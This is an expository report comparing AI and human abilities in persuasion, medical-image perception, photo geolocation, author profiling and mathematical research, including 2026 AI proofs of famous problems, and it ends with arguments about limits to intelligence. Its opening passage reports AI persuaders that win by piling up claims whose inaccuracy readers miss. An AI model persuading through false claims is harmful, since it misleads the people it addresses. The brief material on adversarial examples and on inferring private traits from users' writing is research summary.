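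The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A system may therefore be able to win far more arguments than people can without changing many minds for long.

Persuading people also does not require being right. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. An AI that beats a champion debater has shown that it can influence readers more, not that it understands the policy better.

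### The domains compared

The evidence on biology is mostly Amodei's argument, while the other domains have at least some measurements. Nothing in this report tests his guess about materials and human conflict.

| Domain | Main sources of the limit | How near people seem to be | A supposed ceiling that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Slow experiments, ambiguous data, complexity | Probably far away, on Amodei's argument | Doubts about AI's usefulness, which its success with protein structures weakened |
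| Telephone speech | Unclear sound | Near | The human error rate fell when transcribers took more care |
| Children's life outcomes | Missing information, chance, too few families | Unknown, because the contest tested only statistical models | None so far |
| Weather | Chaos | Forecasters already depend on computers | AI models needed about 40 years of records, not 10³⁰; the two-week limit is in dispute |
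| World events | Hidden information, chance | Unknown | Superforecasters did much better than earlier experts had |
| Persuasion by text | Readers' willingness to change their minds, writing speed | Perhaps near at human speed, well below without that restriction | AI averaged 13.9 points, against 9.9 for the best person |

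## Can machines perceive what people cannot?

People already catch nearly everything in a telephone recording, so a machine transcribing it has little room to do better. People may miss much more in other signals, such as medical images.

Machines can outdo human perception in two ways. They can receive signals that our senses don't, as an infrared camera or a radio telescope does, or they can find patterns we overlook in signals we do receive. Scientific instruments have done the first for centuries, usually by producing a picture or a number that people can read. In Majumdar's formula, a new sensor can raise the reliability ceiling because it adds information about the answer. Finding an overlooked pattern doesn't change the ceiling, but it shows that people were further below it than they thought.

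### What a photograph of the eye gives away

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts that doctors don't normally read from such images.

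Given a randomly chosen man and woman, the networks rated the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97), compared with 50% for guessing. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

Other predictions were much weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the average error for systolic blood pressure was 11.4 mmHg, compared with 14.6 for guessing the average every time. For the risk of a major cardiovascular event within five years, the AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. But age alone gave 0.66, so a network that had learned only to estimate age could have come close to 0.70. These three cardiovascular AUCs are uncertain because only 150 people in the test group had such an event.

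Predicting sex from retinal photographs is the clearest case of a machine finding what people miss. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites experiments in which ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs better than chance. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the reported AUC of 0.97. Other groups have since predicted sex from retinal photographs, including the diabetic retinopathy group, which used far fewer images.

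Poplin and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using by mapping the areas that most influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists who examined 100 images found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, while those for age and smoking highlighted blood vessels. The maps came from smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions, and they show only where a cue might be. A highlighted optic disc could matter for its size, colour or shape. Years later, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

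### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict, from medical images alone, whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

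Radiologists generally believe that they can't identify a patient's race from medical images, and Gichoya and colleagues relied on that belief without reporting a test of it. A later study found that an AI model was better than board-certified radiologists at predicting traits such as age and race from chest X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, barely changed the networks' performance.

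They also trained networks on images with the broad shapes filtered out, leaving only fine texture. The networks still did well on pictures so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The signal also appeared in more than one part of the image. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a network given only the top middle ninth of each X-ray distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.88, although the bottom middle ninth gave only 0.60.

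However, when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on images chosen so that each racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means throwing images away, so the network may have had less to learn from. But disease may also explain more than the test on diagnoses suggested, because a list of diagnoses leaves out how severe each disease is.

### What were the networks picking up?

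Race is a social category, and Gichoya and colleagues say that people often confuse it with genetic ancestry. A network could predict race from differences in people's bodies, in their health and living conditions, or in how hospitals take their medical images.

Later work gives some support to the last of these. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the predictions to how the X-rays were taken, and reports that correcting for this made diagnostic models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built an AI system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ, and concluded that networks tell racial groups apart by differences in how the X-rays were taken, not by anatomy. However, the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time on a test with known answers, so its conclusion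 is worth following up but far from proven.

This explanation has to account for the networks also working when Gichoya and colleagues used images from a single hospital or a single type of machine. Staff might still have positioned patients differently or chosen different settings for them, but nobody has shown that this explains the whole effect.

By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart at more than one institution, but predicted race less accurately, and did so even less accurately when tested elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the networks were mostly predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups, as a shortcut. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity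 without images, from vital signs alone.

A network can learn this information without being trained to. In *Reading Race*, the researchers froze the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.86. MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographic traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This suggests that they use those traits as shortcuts, although a correlation between models can't prove it.

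An example shows why shortcuts are a problem. Suppose two hospitals treat the same number of patients, and 80% of patients at the first have a lung disease, compared with 20% at the second. The first hospital's scanner leaves a faint texture on every image. A network that detects the texture can tell whether a patient has the disease 80% of the time from the texture alone. If both hospitals then buy the same new scanner, the network's accuracy falls to 50%. The network found a real pattern that no doctor had noticed, but it had nothing to do with what causes the disease.

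### Useful features that people can't see

Networks also use patterns in ordinary photographs that people can't see. Since about 2013, researchers have known that they can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat, for example, by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often work by changing patterns that really do help to tell dogs from cats. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a sign that the classifier had a bug.

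They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all images. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

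E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To show that non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog invisibly until an existing classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for a collection of pictures, trained a new classifier on the results and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

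In one version they chose each new label at random, so a picture's visible content was almost useless for predicting its label. In a stricter version they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal photographs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal photographs, a version of ImageNet |
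|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most convincing because the visible evidence pointed the wrong way in every training picture. The classifiers could only have done so well by learning something from the invisible changes that also holds in unaltered photographs. (With random labels, a little visible information can leak through, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.)

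These features mislead because a small change can reverse them. Someone can do this deliberately to fool the classifier. A new camera or a different file compression method might also do it by accident, though the experiment did not test that.

Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular network and give a new classifier nothing useful to learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are much less useful than they seem, because they help little when researchers train networks by other methods.

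The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because our eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because we can't take in a fine pattern spread across a whole image. It also discusses whether we would want to use them to classify things if we could see them. The answer probably depends on where the pattern comes from, since a pattern in the animal's fur tells us something about dogs and one produced by their owners' cameras doesn't.

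### Locating photographs

The networks described so far each learned a narrow task. Models with broader training can also work out where someone took a photograph. We can compare them with expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people locate street scenes from around the world.

In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) adapted a general image model to this task. The resulting model placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot, ranked among the top 0.01% of players in a blind test, and won all six of its games against one of the world's best professionals. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, a general chatbot model, narrowly outscored a highly ranked player in an informal match of five rounds, too few to tell which of them was better. OpenAI has not announced any special training of o3 for the game.

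People can name most of the clues in this game, unlike the cue for race in X-rays. Expert players study road markings, bollards, plants and the colour of the soil. They also learn which camera Google used in each country and what its car looked like. These last clues are a shortcut, much like the texture from the hospital scanner, because they help in the game but not with a holiday photograph.

### Reading people from their writing

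Language models can infer facts about writers that the writers never stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to guess each user's traits, such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first answer was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that suggests the commuter lives in Melbourne.

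This study can't show that the model was more perceptive than people, because people supplied the correct answers. Those people could search the internet and see which forums the comments came from, and the model could do neither. But the model worked about 240 times faster and cost about a hundredth as much. One person could have made most of these inferences for a few users, but not for millions.

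There is less good evidence on identifying authors, and skilled people sometimes do very well at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five such people misjudged only one article, and they did better than most of the automatic detectors tested. This task is easier than naming one author among thousands, for which conclusive comparisons between models and skilled people are hard to find.

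### What people still see better

Models that process both images and text can work out where a photograph was taken and still fail to tell whether two circles overlap. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four leading models of the time simple visual tasks, such as counting the places where two lines cross or identifying the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58%, while the researchers expected people to score 100%.

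The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Probes also showed that the part of the model that processes the image kept enough information to solve the tasks, but that the language model failed to use it.

Later tests found similar gaps. In *ClockBench* (2025), people read analogue clocks correctly 89% of the time, compared with 13% for the best model. *BabyVision* (2026) tested visual skills that children develop early, such as telling similar shapes apart and following a line through a tangle. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 50% and adults about 94%.

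All these scores predate GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC Prize's games show that such a gap can close within months. The scores still show that a model's perception can be far better than ours on one task and worse than a child's on another.

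## How far beyond people have systems gone in reasoning and science?

Testers already know the answers in tests of perception, such as reading clocks, but research often involves questions nobody has answered, so a system has a chance to do more than match people. It might do experts' work faster or more cheaply, solve a problem they have tried and failed to solve, or come up with an idea that changes how other researchers work.

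Cunningham's tests of "superhuman" distinguish doing experts' work from solving open problems. A system that does experts' work can at most match the best human answer to each question, while one that solves an open problem beats the best human answer, because nobody had one. None of his tests measures whether an idea changes a field, since a correct answer may be of no use for anything else.

### Problems with known answers

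FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote them and know the answers, which a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% by Epoch's count, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the score as 98%.

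Astra's score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the mistakes Epoch had found in the original set, including a faulty grader. Faulty problems lower even a perfect solver's score, so the corrections probably explain some of the rise, but far from all of it.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

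In a project called First Proof, mathematicians also tested AI systems on ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thirty expert referees graded proofs from four systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees also judged clarity and the accuracy of citations, so the test was closer to ordinary research than finding an answer that a program can check. Because the mathematicians had already solved all ten problems, the test doesn't show whether AI can solve problems that people haven't.

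### Open problems on a fixed budget

Companies' announcements are poor evidence of how often a system can solve open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it did not disclose how many. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI developers in general announce their successes and not their failures, and often leave out the cost and how much people helped.

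Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid these difficulties. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many are obscure, and Bloom says AI systems solved a number of those by slightly changing well-known techniques. He therefore picked the hardest and most interesting of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. His selection became 68 separate conjectures, each chosen so that a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

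The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. They had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help. Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

At $300 an attempt, Astra's successes cost roughly $10,000 each, which is cheap for an important open problem. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. By then they had spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. It made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

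One of the five solutions settled a question from 1931, probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. The question is how small the largest of *n* such numbers can be. Doubling each time gives half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

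The low overall score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier solved another famous Erdős problem, about distances between points, with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the original proof could cite.

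Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. These solutions show that newer systems can solve more of the problems, but not how many they would solve at $300 per problem.

### Hundreds of papers at once

That release, in early October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts written by a model that OpenAI had not made public. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. It has since retracted some because of mistakes, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which does not say how many. Until mathematicians have checked the rest, the number of manuscripts is weak evidence of how much the model has discovered.

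According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI claimed three more major results on 26 October. One is a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning a needle in the smallest possible space. Mathematicians had proved it only for up to three dimensions. Another disproves a widely held assumption about how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both, so experts can examine it.

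The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, but at first showed it only to a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee accepted the proof on 10 November. The committee checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, then published the code but not the model's 1,147-page written proof. The proof covers only half of the official problem. The other half, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains open.

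### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The institute accepts an answer in which an outside force acts on the fluid, as long as the force is smooth.

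OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid under such a force can start at rest and still break down. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, using a model that OpenAI says is much more capable than Astra. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

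OpenAI's staff did a good deal to direct this work. They started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful results between the groups.

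The general strategy also came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had learned to build a solution that breaks down by combining an infinite series of well-behaved layers. But combining the layers could also make the outside force rough, which the Clay Institute's rules do not allow. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth, which the leading specialists had not managed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

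Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had also drawn on his work. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI on similar problems and kept drafts in one of OpenAI's products. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the drafts. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

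The proof has mostly held up so far. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Institute has said the question has "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but its rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance before it considers a prize. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that a fluid can break down even without an outside force. That claim is still unconfirmed because they did not release a file of numbers that others need to check a key step.

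### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in that estimate to the zeros of a particular function, which are the inputs for which its value is zero. He conjectured that all the zeros lie on one line, apart from a simple series at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many. The hypothesis implies that the errors in the estimate are as small as they can be.

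Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. Using several checkers guards against bugs in Lean, since different programs are unlikely to share the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

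Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic have since used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT also reported favourable results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI can win the prize.

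Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a simplified version of the problem that he understood and steering Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied key steps and, he said, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Astra's two Erdős solutions on the fixed budget are less famous, but Astra found them without human guidance.

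The Riemann proof is also harder to dismiss as a lucky choice of problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's argument that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That seems right, although one success on a problem named in advance doesn't give a success rate.

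### Proteins, algorithms and enzymes

In the natural sciences, the clearest success is an older and much narrower system. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that its median error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

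AlphaFold learned from tens of thousands of protein shapes that people had already worked out in laboratories, and experiments remain the standard for judging its predictions. It shows that a machine can find a usable pattern that biologists had missed in data they had studied for decades, but not that a general system can reason better than biologists.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a computer program, keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test, and repeats the process. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, even when the numbers are complex. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. The saving over Strassen's method is only about 2%, but it grows when a program uses the new method repeatedly on larger matrices.

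DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It reported that the system matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. These problems suit the method because a program can score every attempt, so AlphaEvolve can learn from partial success.

A more recent claim in biology is much harder to assess. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, how much Claude discovered depends on what those findings already contained.

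### Which of these results are superhuman?

Cunningham designed his tests for answers with a measurable error. To apply them to open problems, we can count the best human answer to an unsolved problem as no answer.

| Result | What people had beforehand | Strength it supports |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The authors knew the answers | Probably strong, since few if any mathematicians could solve nearly all of them |
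| Erdős problems, fixed budget | No solution to any of the 68 | Super-strong on two problems, no advantage on the other 66 |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A strategy, but no complete proof | Super-strong, for agents that people directed |
| Riemann hypothesis | No proof | Super-strong, for a mathematician and Claude together |
| AlphaFold | Less accurate methods of prediction | Strong, compared with other methods but not with experiments |
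| AlphaEvolve | A best known answer to each problem | Super-strong on about a fifth of the problems tried |
| Enzyme system | Four years of research in Copenhagen | Unclear |

A system can therefore pass the super-strong test on one problem and fail on most others of the same kind. The mathematical results show that there is no general ceiling at what people have already proved, but not that AI is better than mathematicians at research as a whole.

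### Have the results changed any field?

AlphaFold has gone beyond people in predicting protein structures. Biologists now use its predictions routinely, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It changed biology as a new instrument would, by supplying results, but it did not offer a new theory of how proteins fold.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous mathematical problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Still, they regard AI's solutions to three well-known Erdős problems as a turning point. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system has produced an idea researchers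 can use.

The Yang–Mills proof looks more like the completion of an existing programme. It builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans might have finished the job by the 1990s. He thinks the half that remains open has no comparable work to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system solved it soon, that would be much stronger evidence that such systems can devise their own approach to a problem.

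Mathematicians also shape their field by asking good questions, which none of these tests measures. Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says it is often harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi notes that after OpenAI announced Astra's August 2026 results, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove one of them in an ordinary chat. The earlier obstacle may have been partly that nobody had asked the models. But knowing that a problem has a solution is a large hint, so these later proofs were easier than Astra's.

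### Where no program can check the answer

Nearly all the strongest results come from fields where a program can quickly reject a wrong answer. Developers can use this check to train the model, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the finished system can use it to discard bad attempts. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

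In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the research agents whose papers graders rejected had no such check. They also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the systems that produced the latest proofs, so the difference in models may explain part of the contrast. A fair comparison would give one system both kinds of task and would need a way to compare their difficulty, because the Riemann hypothesis is far harder for people than writing an acceptable conference paper.

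More computation can partly make up for poor judgement when checking ideas takes little time and effort. Ten thousand agents can each try a different idea for a proof, and the proof checker Lean will accept only valid proofs. If they had ten thousand ideas for a drug, somebody would still have to choose which few to test on patients.

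## Is there an upper limit to intelligence, and how near to it are people?

OpenAI's 10,000 agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours partly because there were many of them and they worked quickly. A group can have both advantages even if no member thinks better than a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines could eventually be much more intelligent than any biological mind.

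*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's chapter summary, explains Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that chimpanzees can't. (The physicist David Deutsch thinks no explanation is beyond people in principle.) Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the others.

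His argument about speed starts from hardware. Electronic components can operate about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. But *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a chip does very little in one clock tick. On a widely used AI chip, reading from even the fastest cache takes about 30 ticks, and a model needs a great many such steps to write one token.

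Comparing how long people and machines take to do the same task is more useful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment, the AI wrote at least 490 times as fast as the debaters. At that speed, it could do a year of a person's uninterrupted thinking in about 18 hours, provided it never had to wait for anything.

People are slow by another measure too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a person's behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. Ten bits per second is the pace of a very fast typist, using Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. At that rate, 16 hours a day for 50 years adds up to a little over a gigabyte.

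Adding more minds is a less dependable way to increase intelligence. Ten people looking for the same fact online may find it only slightly sooner than one person. In 1999, Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players.

### Why brains can't simply grow

Brains have physical limits that computers don't share. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick calculate that a human brain can't usefully be more than about 10 to 20 centimetres across, and ours are already within that range. A larger brain needs longer connections and more blood vessels, which take up space, and its signals travel further.

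Energy is also scarce. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites an estimate that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons fired more than about three times a second on average. It has enough energy for only about 1% of them to be active at once. Cooling is difficult as well, because the blood that carries the heat away arrives at body temperature.

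*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that trade-offs like these need not limit artificial minds. A data centre can fill a warehouse and use millions of times as much power as a brain. Light crosses a 300-metre building in a microsecond, about a thousandth of the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross a brain. So artificial minds can use much more hardware than brains do, but we can't tell from this how much more intelligent it would make them.

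### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argues that we can learn almost nothing about the upper limit to intelligence from the most able people. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he describes humanity as "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster.

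He also argues from genetics that any complex ability must depend mostly on genes that nearly everyone has. If an ability required ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. A genius would therefore have the same basic design as everyone else, with small variations.

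Critics of this argument accept that people have similar brains but say that human ability still varies widely. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees partly supports them. He notes that we share about 95% of our genetic material with chimpanzees, and the remaining difference was enough to take us to the Moon. He could reply that people have whole abilities that chimpanzees lack, whereas people differ from one another only in degree. But Amodei observes that the same few biologists often make several major discoveries, which suggests that even differences in degree may matter a great deal.

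The width of the human range of intelligence mostly affects how long machines will take to cross it. If the range is narrow, a system could go from the level of a poor scientist to that of a great one quickly. If it is wide, the same improvement could take decades. Neither case implies that intelligence has a limit at the top of the human range.

### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks people may already be close to the best possible intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, making a system more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

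For example, if the best possible learner needed 10 examples to master a skill and a person needed 12, a machine could need at most two fewer than the person. If the person needed 10,000, a machine could need up to 9,990 fewer. Chollet's definition implies a ceiling, but we need evidence to know how near people are to it.

Towell cites people's score of about 85% on the first ARC test as evidence that they learn efficiently, though ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for an AI model. Astra's results on the newer games are more relevant, because it needed only about half as many actions as the typical successful player, which means most people were well short of the optimum, at least in those games. Chollet could fairly answer that Astra had learned from a vast amount of text before it played, which counts as experience under his definition. People look far more efficient than Astra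 if we include that text.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, because two equally efficient learners could still differ enormously in speed and memory. Chollet replies that people can get most of a machine's advantages by using tools such as notebooks and databases.

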